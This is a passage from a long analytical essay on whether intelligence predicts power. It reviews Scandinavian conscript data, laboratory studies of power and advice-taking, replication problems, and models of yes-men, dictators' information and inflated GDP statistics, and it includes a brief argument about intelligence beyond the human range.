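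Family background can't be the main explanation for this pattern in Sweden, although a rich family could give a boy both a good education and good connections. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings and found that the gap in cognitive scores was still 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. The fathers of elected councillors also had incomes very close to those of the population. Family background may matter much more in countries where candidates need to raise a lot of money.

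*Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2022) used conscript tests and municipal elections from 1996 to 2017 to study politicians in Finland, where voters choose between individual candidates. In Sweden, the parties largely decide which of their candidates get seats. Despite this difference, the study found that Finnish politicians' advantage in general cognitive ability was practically identical to that of Swedish politicians. Leadership motivation, dutifulness and a drive to achieve predicted political selection best. Among the cognitive skills, verbal reasoning mattered most, followed by arithmetic and then visuospatial reasoning.

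Noncognitive traits are also a stronger predictor than intelligence in the Swedish data on chief executives, but this may not hold for success in general. In 2022 Zisman and Ganzach argued that researchers had greatly exaggerated the importance of personality relative to intelligence. Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries replied in *Comment on "The claim that personality is more important than intelligence"* that this attempt to replicate their earlier work had disregarded that work's main message.

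### Does power track height more closely than intelligence?

Patel's guess about height is wrong for Swedish chief executives if intelligence means general cognitive ability. The heads of large companies were 1.04 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability and 0.67 standard deviations (4.4 centimetres) above average in height. Cognitive ability was more than twice as good as height at predicting who became a chief executive, whether or not the regression included the other traits. Adams and colleagues calculated that each extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

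But Patel was talking about the narrower, shape-rotating kind of intelligence, and the closest measure of that in the Swedish data is the spatial part of the test. The heads of large companies scored 0.65 standard deviations above average on it and were 0.67 above average in height, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 148 men. So spatial ability and height are roughly tied, but Patel's guess is clearly wrong for verbal and inductive reasoning, where these men scored about one standard deviation above average.

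Height is also partly related to ability. *Height and Leadership* (Lindqvist, 2012) found that Swedish men who were 10 centimetres taller were 2.2 percentage points more likely to be managers, but that about half of the link between height and leadership arose because taller men also scored higher on cognitive and noncognitive tests. *Height and Earnings* (Lundborg, Nystedt and Rooth, 2014) found that height still predicted pay among 450,000 Swedish men after accounting for cognitive and noncognitive skills. The remaining premium came from very short men earning little, so it isn't evidence of how people reach top positions.

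Patel's examples were national rulers, who can be compared with other people on height but not on intelligence. Stulp and colleagues (2013) reviewed research on American presidents, including one study that found them distinctly taller than the average man in the military, but presidents don't take a standard intelligence test. The heads of large Swedish companies are probably the most powerful group for whom both height and intelligence have been measured.

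### Why the extremes rarely coincide

A simple calculation illustrates Klein's point that the most powerful people need not be the most intelligent. If power and intelligence are both normally distributed and have a correlation of r, people who are x standard deviations above the mean in power average r × x standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. With a correlation of 0.3, people 4 standard deviations above the mean in power average 1.2 above it in intelligence, which is an IQ of 118. About 12% of the population has a higher IQ.

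Individuals vary around this average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or about 0.95. The chance that someone exactly 4 standard deviations up in power is also at least 4 up in intelligence is therefore about 1 in 600, which is still about 50 times the chance for a random person. Even a correlation of 0.8, far higher than any in these studies, would only raise the chance to 1 in 11.

This happens because moderately clever people far outnumber brilliant ones. For every person more than 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, nearly 3,000 are between 1 and 1.5 above. Extreme power also takes other traits and a lot of luck, and the larger group will usually contain the person with the best combination of these. For the same reason, the most intelligent people will mostly have only somewhat more power than average, and a few will die poor, as Trevithick did.

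The Swedish data allow a rough check of the correlation between cognitive ability and power. If the 148 heads of large companies were the 148 most powerful businessmen among 1.27 million men, and power followed a normal distribution, they would average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in power. They average 1.04 above it in cognitive ability, and dividing 1.04 by 3.9 gives a correlation of 0.27. This equals the corrected figure from Judge and colleagues, though the exact match is luck, since the 148 exclude women, bankers and anyone whose power didn't come from running a company. But the modest scores of powerful people are about what a correlation of this size predicts.

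### Does intelligence stop helping at the top?

The arithmetic above assumes a straight line, but some studies suggest that the line flattens or even bends down. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the Swedish tests for about 59,000 men and found that average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around 1 standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. A correlation of 0.3 can't explain the plateau by itself, because it would produce a shallow slope, not a flat one.

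The study measured only cognitive ability, so the plateau doesn't establish the sociologists' view, quoted in Fortune (2023), that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability". The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted in its own announcement that the results leave open how top wages relate to other forms of ability, and whether the finding applies outside Sweden or to women.

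The same pattern doesn't seem to hold in Finland. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, using up to 336,000 men with complete earnings records from age 35 to 45. The curves for the two countries looked very similar for the lower 90% of earners, but in Finland the curve was steepest at the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged about the 60th percentile in cognitive ability, those at the 90th averaged the 68th, and the top 1% averaged the 80th.

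Terviö calls the difference a mystery and offers only speculative explanations. Some top earners may take their income as capital gains instead of wages, or future top earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test. The note is a very preliminary draft. The statistics office had replaced each wage in the top 1% with the median of that group. This is the note's main data problem, but it would tend to hide a steep slope rather than create one.

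Pay didn't plateau among the Swedish chief executives either. It rose with cognitive ability in a nearly straight line, even among men in the top few per cent of the test. Keuschnigg's sample may show a plateau partly because it mixes occupations. In the data from Adams and colleagues, finance professionals earned nearly twice as much as engineers but scored lower on the cognitive test. Enough well-paid groups like that could flatten the overall curve, even if cleverer people earned more within each occupation.

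The best-known evidence for an actual decline is a 2017 study by John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton of how managers' intelligence relates to the way others see their leadership. EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?* describes the sample as 379 mid-level managers at seven multinational companies. Their average IQ was 111, and according to Inverse's *Highly Intelligent People Make Terrible Leaders, Say Scientists*, the link between intelligence and effective leadership began to reverse past about 120. The British Psychological Society reports that the decline was clear beyond 128. The very intelligent managers used effective leadership styles less, but were no more likely to use harmful ones such as neglecting their staff.

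This is fairly thin support for Inverse's headline. Only about 50 of the managers would have had an IQ above 128 if their scores varied as much as everyone else's, and managers' scores probably vary less. The University of Lausanne, where Antonakis works, notes that the study relied mainly on subordinates' perceptions rather than objective performance. Antonakis expects very intelligent leaders to have less trouble in strategic roles that depend less on personal relationships.

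Studying only people who are already managers can also distort the results. If a company promotes some employees for their intelligence and others for their social skill, the two traits can be negatively correlated among its managers even if they are unrelated in the population. The cleverest managers would then look worse at dealing with staff, because people with average intelligence and poor social skills were never promoted. The conscript data avoid this problem because the military tested nearly everyone.

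### Nations

Patel's contrast between Trevithick and Britain draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a country's average test score matters far more for its prosperity than a person's own score does for theirs. One extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages within a country, while one extra point in a country's average goes with roughly 6% higher output per person. People who score higher tend to save and cooperate more, and Jones attributes the difference between the two figures to the benefits this brings to everyone around them.

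Patel's version compares a modest correlation for individuals with a strong one for nations, but that difference could appear without spillovers. Suppose each person's income depends on their own intelligence with a correlation of 0.3 and otherwise on luck. In the average for a country of a million people, nearly all the luck cancels out. The correlation between national averages would be almost exactly 1, even though nobody gained from a neighbour's intelligence. Jones's comparison of 1% with 6% is better evidence, because averaging out luck doesn't make the slope steeper.

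The national scores are a weak point. Much of this research used figures compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who had no test results for more than half of the countries in their first collection and filled the gaps with estimates from neighbouring countries. They put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010, estimated the average at about 82, and criticised Lynn's unsystematic choice of samples. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing in Africa as in the West. International school tests in maths and science use much better samples, and economists have found that those scores also predict national growth. So the correlation is probably real, though its exact size is doubtful.

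The causal claim is harder to defend. Rich countries can afford better food, health care and schools, which can all raise test scores. Average scores rose sharply in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain, so living conditions must have a large effect. A competent government could also raise both income and scores. North and South Korea shared a population and a culture until 1945, and their incomes have since diverged enormously under different governments. The sixfold difference between the slopes may therefore reflect many advantages that rich countries have besides clever citizens.

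If Jones is even partly right, individual-level correlations between intelligence and power understate how much intelligence contributes to power. Much of the benefit of an inventor's work goes to other people, and some of it goes to whoever governs them, so a ruler of mediocre intelligence could be very powerful because his engineers are good.

### Beyond the human range

A correlation depends both on how much a trait matters and on how much people in the sample differ in it. In the earlier example, each standard deviation of intelligence adds 0.3 standard deviations of power. If that held at any distance from the average, and intelligence varied ten times as much while luck varied no more than before, the correlation would rise from 0.3 to 0.95. Anyone who dismisses superintelligence because clever people aren't in charge is relying on a correlation that would be much higher in a population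 with larger differences in intelligence.

But nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear at higher levels of intelligence. Extending the Swedish earnings curve upwards would suggest that extra intelligence soon stops mattering, while extending the Finnish one would suggest that it matters more and more. The two curves already differ for the top 10%, even though both come from men of similar ages in neighbouring countries who took similar tests.

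IQ scores also rank people only against other people, and the top band of the Swedish test groups the highest-scoring 4% of men together. The scale doesn't define what 20 standard deviations above average would mean, so multiplying 20 by 0.3 wouldn't give a meaningful prediction.

The conscripts also competed with rivals of roughly their own ability. Between near equals, a slightly better contact or a lucky promotion can easily outweigh a small lead in intelligence, which is much of why the correlations are low. Luck of that size might not be enough against an opponent who could foresee most of a person's moves. But all the conscripts could legally sign contracts, own shares and stand for election, so the data can't show how far intelligence would get someone with none of those rights.

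## Laboratory experiments: what holding power does to judgement

The Swedish conscripts were tested before their careers, so their scores can't show what power later did to anyone's thinking. A leader could take office with good judgement and lose it there. Studying people already in office doesn't show whether power changed their judgement either, because someone with poor judgement at 60 might already have had poor judgement at 30.

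Psychologists try to get around this by assigning power at random. If a coin toss decides who is in charge, the people in charge should on average be no cleverer than everyone else. Any later difference in their judgement must then come from the power or from luck. But a laboratory can only give people a very limited kind of power.

### How experimenters create power

The most literal method is to make one volunteer a manager and another a subordinate. The manager gives instructions or evaluates the subordinate's work. Experimenters can also let one person control something the other wants, such as lottery tickets or part of the payment.

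Recall is the easiest method to run. Participants spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. A control group writes about an ordinary event, such as a trip to the supermarket.

Recalling a time when they had power may change students' *sense of power*, the feeling of being able to influence others, but it doesn't change their power in the sense used so far. A student who has just described bossing a younger brother around can't bring about any more outcomes than before. Most psychological research on power is about the sense of power. Körner, Schütz and Petersen, in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, note that actual power and the sense of power usually go together, and that an influential review assumed that findings about one would apply to the other.

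Even the feeling of power can be hard to produce. Körner and his co-authors first tried having people unscramble sentences, but this left the high-power group feeling very slightly less powerful than the low-power group. They then asked people to imagine either choosing a flatmate from a pile of applications or urgently needing a room in an unattractive flat, and the two groups' feelings of power differed by more than a standard deviation.

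Experimenters typically check whether the recall task has worked by asking how powerful the person felt during the event they wrote about, not how powerful they feel now. So someone could describe a memory accurately and pass the check without any change in their state of mind.

### The weight of advice

Many of these experiments test how people use advice. You estimate a number, such as the value of the coins in a jar. Then you see another person's estimate and can revise your own. The *weight of advice* is how far you move towards the advice, as a share of the distance you could have moved:

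weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if you ignore the advice and 1 if you adopt it completely. Suppose your first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and your final estimate is 110. You moved 10 out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. If the true value is 130, your error fell from 30 to 20. Averaging 100 and 140 would have given you 120, with an error of 10.

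Averaging works well here because the two estimates are on opposite sides of the truth, so the errors partly cancel. When both are on the same side, the error of the average is halfway between the two errors. Averaging the estimates therefore never does worse, on average, than picking one of them at random.

It still makes sense to ignore an adviser who is bad enough. If your errors are independent and neither of you tends to guess too high or too low, averaging your two estimates is more accurate than using yours alone, as long as the adviser's typical error is less than about 1.7 times yours. (The average has an error variance of (a + b)/4, where a is your variance and b is the adviser's, and this is less than a whenever b is less than 3a.) People rarely have grounds to think they are that much more accurate than a stranger, but they usually give advice a weight well below 0.5.

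### Confidence and advice

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies on whether power makes people more inclined to discount advice. In one, 63 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees at seven American universities. Those who saw themselves as more powerful gave less weight to advice, with a correlation of −0.33. This could be because stubborn people feel more powerful, so the next study induced a feeling of power in randomly chosen participants.

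In that study, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Each then wrote about having power, lacking power or what they had eaten in the past three days, before seeing the advice. The average weight given to the advice was 0.19 in the power group, 0.28 in the powerless group and 0.26 in the control group. The power group was also more confident in its first estimates, though the writing can't have improved them because they were made beforehand.

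Participants thought the advice was another person's guess, but it was the correct answer rounded to the nearest dollar, so giving it less weight was bound to hurt accuracy. To test whether the same thing happens with realistic advice, See and her colleagues gave 126 students good and bad guesses from earlier students. This time the power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and the powerless group gave it 0.25. The power group's final estimates of tuition were off by $10,015 on average, and the powerless group's by $8,748.

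The paper's discussion describes the power group's final judgements as significantly less accurate, but the p-value was 0.086. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in 12 if power had no effect. A comparison with averaging gives stronger evidence that power reduced accuracy. If all the students had averaged their own estimates with their advisers', the two groups would have been off by $8,473 and $8,250. The power group's actual error was $1,542 larger than this benchmark, while the powerless group's was only $498 larger, a significant difference (p = 0.013).

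The gap in accuracy also looks too big for its supposed cause. With equally good advisers and independent errors, lowering the weight from 0.25 to 0.19 should increase the typical error by about 5%, but the power group's error was 14% larger, presumably in part by luck.

The remaining study was a survey rather than a laboratory experiment. In it, 208 people about to start business school rated their own power at work, and about four co-workers per person rated how open that person was to advice. The correlation between power and openness was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. It became statistically significant after controlling for gender, how long the co-workers had known the person, and whether they thought the person was a good leader. Co-workers rated people they considered good leaders as much more open to advice, with a correlation of 0.57, though this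 may only reflect a tendency to rate colleagues they like favourably.

### Ignoring experts

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports much larger effects. In the first experiment, 107 students guessed the weight of people in photographs, wrote a recall essay and then guessed again with advice. They could earn $1 for each guess within ten pounds of the true weight. The second experiment used jars of coins with 132 students, and the third used photographs again with 199 students. The table gives the share of judgements in which people ignored the advice completely.

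| Experiment and adviser | After recalling power | After recalling powerlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1: random earlier participant | 65.6% | 25.7% |
| 2: adviser with no practice | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| 2: adviser with ten practice rounds | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| 3: average performer | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| 3: performer in the top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

People who had recalled powerlessness listened much more to an expert adviser than to an average one. Those who had recalled power ignored both about equally often. Tost and her co-authors think an expert threatens a powerful person's standing, which makes that person competitive, then more confident, and finally unwilling to take the advice. Participants who had recalled power did report feeling more competitive than the others when the adviser was an expert, but not when the adviser was average.

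In the last experiment, 202 adults all recalled having power. Half expected to work with the adviser afterwards, and half expected to compete against them. Those expecting to compete ignored the expert 38.7% of the time, compared with 15.1% for those expecting to cooperate. If that result is right, how often powerful people ignore an expert depends a lot on whether the expert looks like a rival.

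However, it is hard to believe that a few sentences about an old memory could have effects this large. In the second experiment the average weights were 0.14 and 0.63, a difference five to eight times as large as those See and her co-authors found with similar essays and the same measure.

Francesca Gino's involvement is another reason for caution about the four experiments on power and advice. Data Colada, a blog about research methods and fraud, reported evidence of data tampering in four studies from other papers she co-wrote. Gino denies wrongdoing, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments on power and advice. The site doesn't check these reports, and a listing isn't evidence of a problem with a paper. But the smaller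 effects found by See and her co-authors are a safer basis for conclusions about power and advice.

### Overconfident decisions

Confidence can do damage by leading people to ignore advice or to bet on their own knowledge. Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012) tested the second of these in five experiments, reported in *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making*. Three used recall, one measured people's power at work and one assigned high-power and low-power roles. All five linked power to overconfident decisions, and powerful participants lost money as a result.

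*Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), the press release for the study, describes two of the experiments. In one, people wrote an essay recalling either power or powerlessness, then answered six factual questions and bet on the accuracy of their answers. Those who had recalled power lost money, while those who had recalled powerlessness bet more carefully and didn't. In the experiment with assigned roles, everyone also took a "leadership aptitude" test and received a fake score. The powerful again lost more money, except those who got a low score and were told they might be less competent than others. The effect also disappeared in the workplace experiment when people weren't thinking about their power.

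Denting a powerful person's ego may reduce their overconfidence, but it may also lower their opinion of the people who could help them. Cho and Fast (2012) found that people in high-power roles who got threatening feedback about their competence responded by disparaging their partners' competence, while people in low-power roles did not. The high-power participants did this less when a subordinate had thanked them for earlier help.

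Power can even affect beliefs about pure chance. In *Illusory Control*, Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues (2008) found that either recalling an experience of power or taking a manager's role led people to think they could control things that they couldn't. In one experiment, people could roll a die themselves or have someone else roll it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll, compared with 58% of the low-power group (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2008). This choice was harmless because the odds are the same whoever rolls, but a general who overestimated his control over the effects of weather could lose an army.

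Körner and colleagues tested a subtler kind of overconfidence in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. Preregistration means publishing the research plan before collecting data, so that researchers can't pick whichever analysis happens to work. The studies tested the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which is the belief that you understand how something works, such as a sewing machine, until you have to explain it. People rate their understanding, write a step-by-step explanation and then rate themselves again, usually lower. Power increased general overconfidence in these studies but had only a small effect on this illusion, so having to explain a mechanism seems to lower powerful people's confidence in their understanding about as much as other people's.

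### Seeing things from someone else's position

In the best-known experiment on power and perspective-taking, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) had 57 students recall having or lacking power. The high-power group also divided some lottery tickets between themselves and another person. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead as quickly as possible. A third of the high-power group drew the E so that it read correctly from their own point of view but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the low-power group. In other experiments in the paper, powerful people were more likely to assume that others would read a message the way they did, and were worse at recognising emotions in faces.

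The result has not held up well. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the experiment in person and with British and American participants online. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio, for which 1 means no effect, was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. The original percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 with the groups reversed, both far outside that interval. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, records another failed replication in Many Labs 3 (2016), in which researchers at many universities repeated ten findings.

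Power posing is the field's best-known failure. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from a study of 42 people, that holding expansive rather than hunched poses for two minutes raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people more willing to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people. Those in expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and gambling didn't change. The following year, Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effect. A 2022 meta-analysis covering nearly 10,000 participants found that posture affected how people said they felt but found no reliable effect on hormones.

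This is a reason to be careful with the recall experiments too, because a method can change the feelings people report without changing much else. Researchers also disagree about what some replications found. *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* (2009) distinguished power over other people from freedom from other people's control, and its critics later repeated the work. In their reply, *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers concede that the results on stereotyping were weaker, which they blame on an unreliable measure, but they still read the replication as largely supporting them.

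### Evidence that power helps people think

On some tasks, people with more power think better than people with less. Pamela Smith and colleagues (2008) ran four experiments on executive function, the mental processes that keep thought and action directed at a goal. Low-power participants were worse than high-power ones at keeping track of changing information, suppressing automatic responses and planning ahead. The fourth experiment traced the problem to participants losing sight of their goal. The paper's title attributes the effect to *lacking* power, so these results don't necessarily mean that having a lot of power makes anyone sharper than normal.

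Other experiments link power to focusing on what is relevant to a goal and ignoring the rest. See and her co-authors describe work in which powerful people were harder to influence, which is an advantage when the influence is bad. Powerful people copied less from the examples they saw when making drawings, and were more willing to admit that a tedious task was tedious when others had praised it.

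These findings conflict less with the advice experiments than they appear to. In the experiment with 254 adults, and in those of Tost and her co-authors, people made their first estimates before the essay, so the experiments can't show whether feeling powerful would have improved those estimates. They measure only how people used advice afterwards, whereas the executive-function tasks measure how people think unaided.

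Someone could therefore think more clearly alone and still end up less accurate. Assume a person and their adviser start out equally accurate and make independent errors. If the person then lowers the weight they give advice from 0.28 to 0.19, their own first estimates would need to become about 8% more accurate to make up for it. Nobody has measured both effects in the same people, so we don't know which is larger. But the harm from ignoring advice should grow with the number of good advisers a person has, and powerful people tend to have many.

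### Theories that try to fit both

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003 that power directs people towards rewards and opportunities, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats. Their *approach-inhibition theory* explains the losing bets well. It can also explain the poor executive function of the powerless, since watching for threats would leave them less attention to spare. It explains the advice results less well, because a good tip that could earn someone a dollar is also an opportunity.

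According to Ana Guinote's *situated focus theory*, power lets people concentrate on whatever their current goal requires. This theory fits the executive-function results best, but it suggests that powerful people would take more advice when they want to be accurate. In the study with 126 students, about half could enter a draw for a $50 gift card if they were among the ten most accurate, and this made no difference to the results. That counts against the prediction, although a small chance of a gift card may not have changed anyone's goal.

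*Social distance theory* holds that powerful people feel further from others and so think more abstractly. Körner and his co-authors used it to predict that power would strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth, because earlier work had linked that illusion to abstract thinking. They found only a small effect, which gives the theory little support. They also concluded that the earlier work provided only weak evidence for that link.

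Another idea is that power makes people behave more like themselves. In one study that See and her co-authors cite, powerful people who saw themselves as closely tied to others were more generous in settling disputes. If so, power affects a conscientious official and a narcissist very differently, and the average effect doesn't show this. Körner and his co-authors found that power's effect on the illusion depended on narcissism, but only slightly.

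Confidence is the best-supported link between power and bad decisions. In all four studies by See and her co-authors, powerful people were more confident, and confident people took less advice. The betting experiments and the preregistered studies also support this link. None of the broader theories explains why power should both raise confidence and help people concentrate. Situated focus comes closest, if most powerful people are not concentrating on being accurate.

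### From ten minutes of power to decades

The experiments show that power can affect people's judgement even when their ability hasn't changed, which population data can't show. The effects are probably small when participants only recall a time they had power, and the evidence is stronger for effects on confidence and use of advice than on perspective-taking. Applying the findings to a head of state is a long extrapolation, because they come from tasks such as students estimating the coins in a jar.

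Lasting power could damage judgement more than recalling past power does in experiments. A ruler may spend decades hearing that his guesses were brilliant, flattery that participants in the laboratory don't receive. Participants also see an adviser's estimate without asking for it, and the adviser has no reason to fear them. Real subordinates may slant their advice or keep quiet. This makes ignoring them less of a mistake, since advice that only repeats the ruler's opinion deserves no weight.

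There are also reasons to expect less damage. Experienced leaders have had time to learn whom to trust, and many can't act without a cabinet or a board. After twenty years in charge, they may not think about their power much, and Fast and his co-authors found the effect on confidence only when people had their power in mind. The workplace survey is the closest of these studies to real authority, and its correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how much advice people took. But the people in it were 28 on average and supervised about seven others, so it is weak evidence about presidents too.

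Random assignment also removes the effect of selection, which matters outside the laboratory. Confident people may be more likely to seek and gain power, so real rulers could be overconfident even if power had no effect on them. To separate selection from the effect of power, researchers would need records of the same leaders before and after they gained power.

The consequences also differ, because when a ruler ignores good advice the harm usually falls on other people, while a student who ignores a good estimate loses the dollar that an accurate guess would have earned.

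## Records of rulers and executives: errors that power allows to persist

When other people suffer the consequences of a ruler's mistakes, the ruler has less reason to notice them. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, for whom communication and learning were central concepts (Katzenstein, *Karl Deutsch*, 2014), described power in *The Nerves of Government* (1963) as the ability to afford not to learn. A powerful person who is wrong about the world can often make everyone else adapt, while a weak person usually has to change their mind or suffer for it.

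In the laboratory effects, power changes how people think, but it can also let errors persist without doing so. Suppose two shopkeepers wrongly believe that their customers want hats, and each loses $1,000 a month on them. The one with $3,000 in savings has to drop the hats or close within three months, while the one with $300,000 can go on being wrong for 25 years. They were equally wrong at the start, but anyone who surveys the shops a year later will find the mistake only in the richer one.

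In *Dead zones of the imagination*, the anthropologist David Graeber (2012) argues that people who can rely on the fear of force mostly don't do the "interpretive labor" of working out what others want and how others see them. Most ways of influencing people require some of this understanding, but a threat to shoot anyone who crosses a line works on people you know almost nothing about. In South Africa in the 1950s, the apartheid government replaced African workers' extensive papers with a single identity booklet. Police liked it because they no longer had to talk to the workers, who called it the *dompas*, or "stupid pass".

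Graeber makes an exception for opponents of roughly equal strength. Two generals have good reason to try to understand each other, so understanding becomes unnecessary only when one side has an overwhelming advantage. His evidence consists of ethnographies and anecdotes, which can't show how common the pattern is. One anecdote also suggests that the weaker side makes mistakes too. While seeking power of attorney for his dying mother, Graeber put so much effort into trying to understand the officials that he printed his name where he should have signed.

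### The dictator's dilemma

Some rulers badly want to know what people think and still can't find out. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of a 1998 book, the economist Ronald Wintrobe pointed out that a dictator can't use force or money to find out whether his subjects really worship him. The more they fear him, the less they will risk saying anything he might dislike, so he knows less about them and, Wintrobe concluded, has more reason to be afraid. In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest, apparently expecting cheers, but the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

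*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models the argument as a game between a ruler and an opposition, neither of whom knows whether the ruler is popular.

1. The public shows either support or discontent. People always cheer a popular ruler, and out of fear they sometimes cheer an unpopular one too. The more repressive the regime, the more often they do this.
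2. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising guarantees that he survives, but it is costly. It costs less in a more repressive regime, which already has the forces in place.
3. The opposition decides whether to challenge him, which also has a cost. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

If the public shows discontent, the ruler knows he is unpopular and mobilises. If it cheers, both sides have to work out how much the cheering means:

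chance that he is popular, given cheers = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the chance that he is popular before anyone cheers, and q is the chance that people cheer him even though he is unpopular. In the table, which uses made-up numbers, p is 40% and the opposition challenges him only if it thinks he is more than 30% likely to be unpopular.

| Regime | q | Chance that he is popular, given cheers | Cost of mobilising, as a share of the value of power | What happens after cheers |
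|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 77% | 80% | He doesn't mobilise and nobody challenges him |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | He doesn't mobilise and the opposition challenges him |
| Harsh | 90% | 43% | 20% | He mobilises and nobody challenges him |

The moderate ruler has a 57% chance of keeping power if he does nothing, while mobilising would leave him with only half the value of power. He therefore does nothing, and 43% of the time he loses power without having made any error of reasoning. The harsh ruler knows even less about his popularity, but he doesn't need to learn more, because a ready security force keeps him in power. Wintrobe's conclusion that greater power brings greater insecurity therefore doesn't hold in general.

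Gehlbach and colleagues also show that a partly rigged election can help the ruler. Suppose the moderate ruler arranges to win whenever he is popular and 57% of the time when he isn't. A win then makes the opposition 70% sure that he is popular, which is just enough to deter it, and his chance of survival rises to 82%. He has to accept a real risk of losing, because nobody would learn anything from an election he always won.

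In the game, the ruler knows no more than the opposition, but real dictators have informers. Graeber cites the political scientist David Apter's observation that more coercive regimes tend to have less information. People have little reason to tell a repressive regime anything, so it has to rely on spies and secret police, who have reason to tell their superiors what they want to hear.

### Why subordinates agree with the boss

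A subordinate may tell the boss what the boss already believes even when nobody is afraid. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this to subjective performance evaluation, in which a supervisor's opinion determines the reward. In Robin Hanson's explanation of the model (*Why Yes Men*, Overcoming Bias), a boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can get a good estimate by working hard, and the boss has a rougher one. If nobody will ever find out the true number, the boss can only judge the employee's work by how close it comes to the boss's own estimate, so the employee gains by finding out what the boss thinks.

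Suppose an employee's own evidence, which is typically off by 10, points to 60, but the employee has heard that the boss thinks the answer is 100. The boss's opinion is typically off by 20, and what the employee heard typically differs from the boss's actual opinion by about 22. The employee's best guess at the truth is then 64, but the best guess at the boss's opinion is 80, so an employee whose bonus depends on agreeing with the boss will report 80.

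A boss who knows the employee is doing this can correct for some of it, but can't tell how well the employee guessed. With these figures, the boss's estimate would typically be off by 9 after an honest report of 60, compared with about 15 after the yes-man's report. Each level of a hierarchy can add to the loss. If each of five levels passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, about a third reaches the top.

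Under Prendergast's remedy, a firm may have to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, which gives them less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Their result makes yes-men look less inevitable. But a subordinate has to trust the boss to honour the contract after hearing bad news, and if the boss is a dictator, it is hard to see who would enforce it.

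Hanson objects that the boss in the model should hide their opinion until the last moment, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. One explanation he gives is that these bosses have bosses too, and look incompetent if their own staff disagree with them.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that the real problem is in government, because firms that run on flattery lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Losses do provide a check, but a rich firm can absorb them for years, as the shopkeeper with $300,000 could. The model also suggests why governments differ. A ruler can reward accuracy if the truth comes out independently, through a free press or an honest statistics office, but many rulers have shut these down.

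### Inflated growth figures

Satellites provide one check on official statistics that a ruler can't easily shut down. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with changes in night-time brightness in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Brightness rises with economic activity and is hard to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported larger increases in GDP than democracies did.

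Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. In the example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After 21 years at those rates, the reported economy would be about 15% larger than the real one. The comparison could mislead if an extra factory gave off less light in an autocracy than in a democracy. He checked for this in his April 2018 draft and found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity didn't explain the gap.

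The ruler may know that the figures are false. In the draft, the exaggeration was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for some foreign aid. This timing suggests that governments often inflate the figures to mislead voters and foreigners. It is weaker evidence that officials are fooling the ruler. But a ruler can mislead others and be misled at the same time. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results, and after that no sensible statistician would have brought Stalin bad news. Democracies can exaggerate their figures too. Ho Fai Chan of Queensland University of Technology and co-authors found that overstating growth by 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of voters who intended to support the incumbent.

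### China's Great Famine

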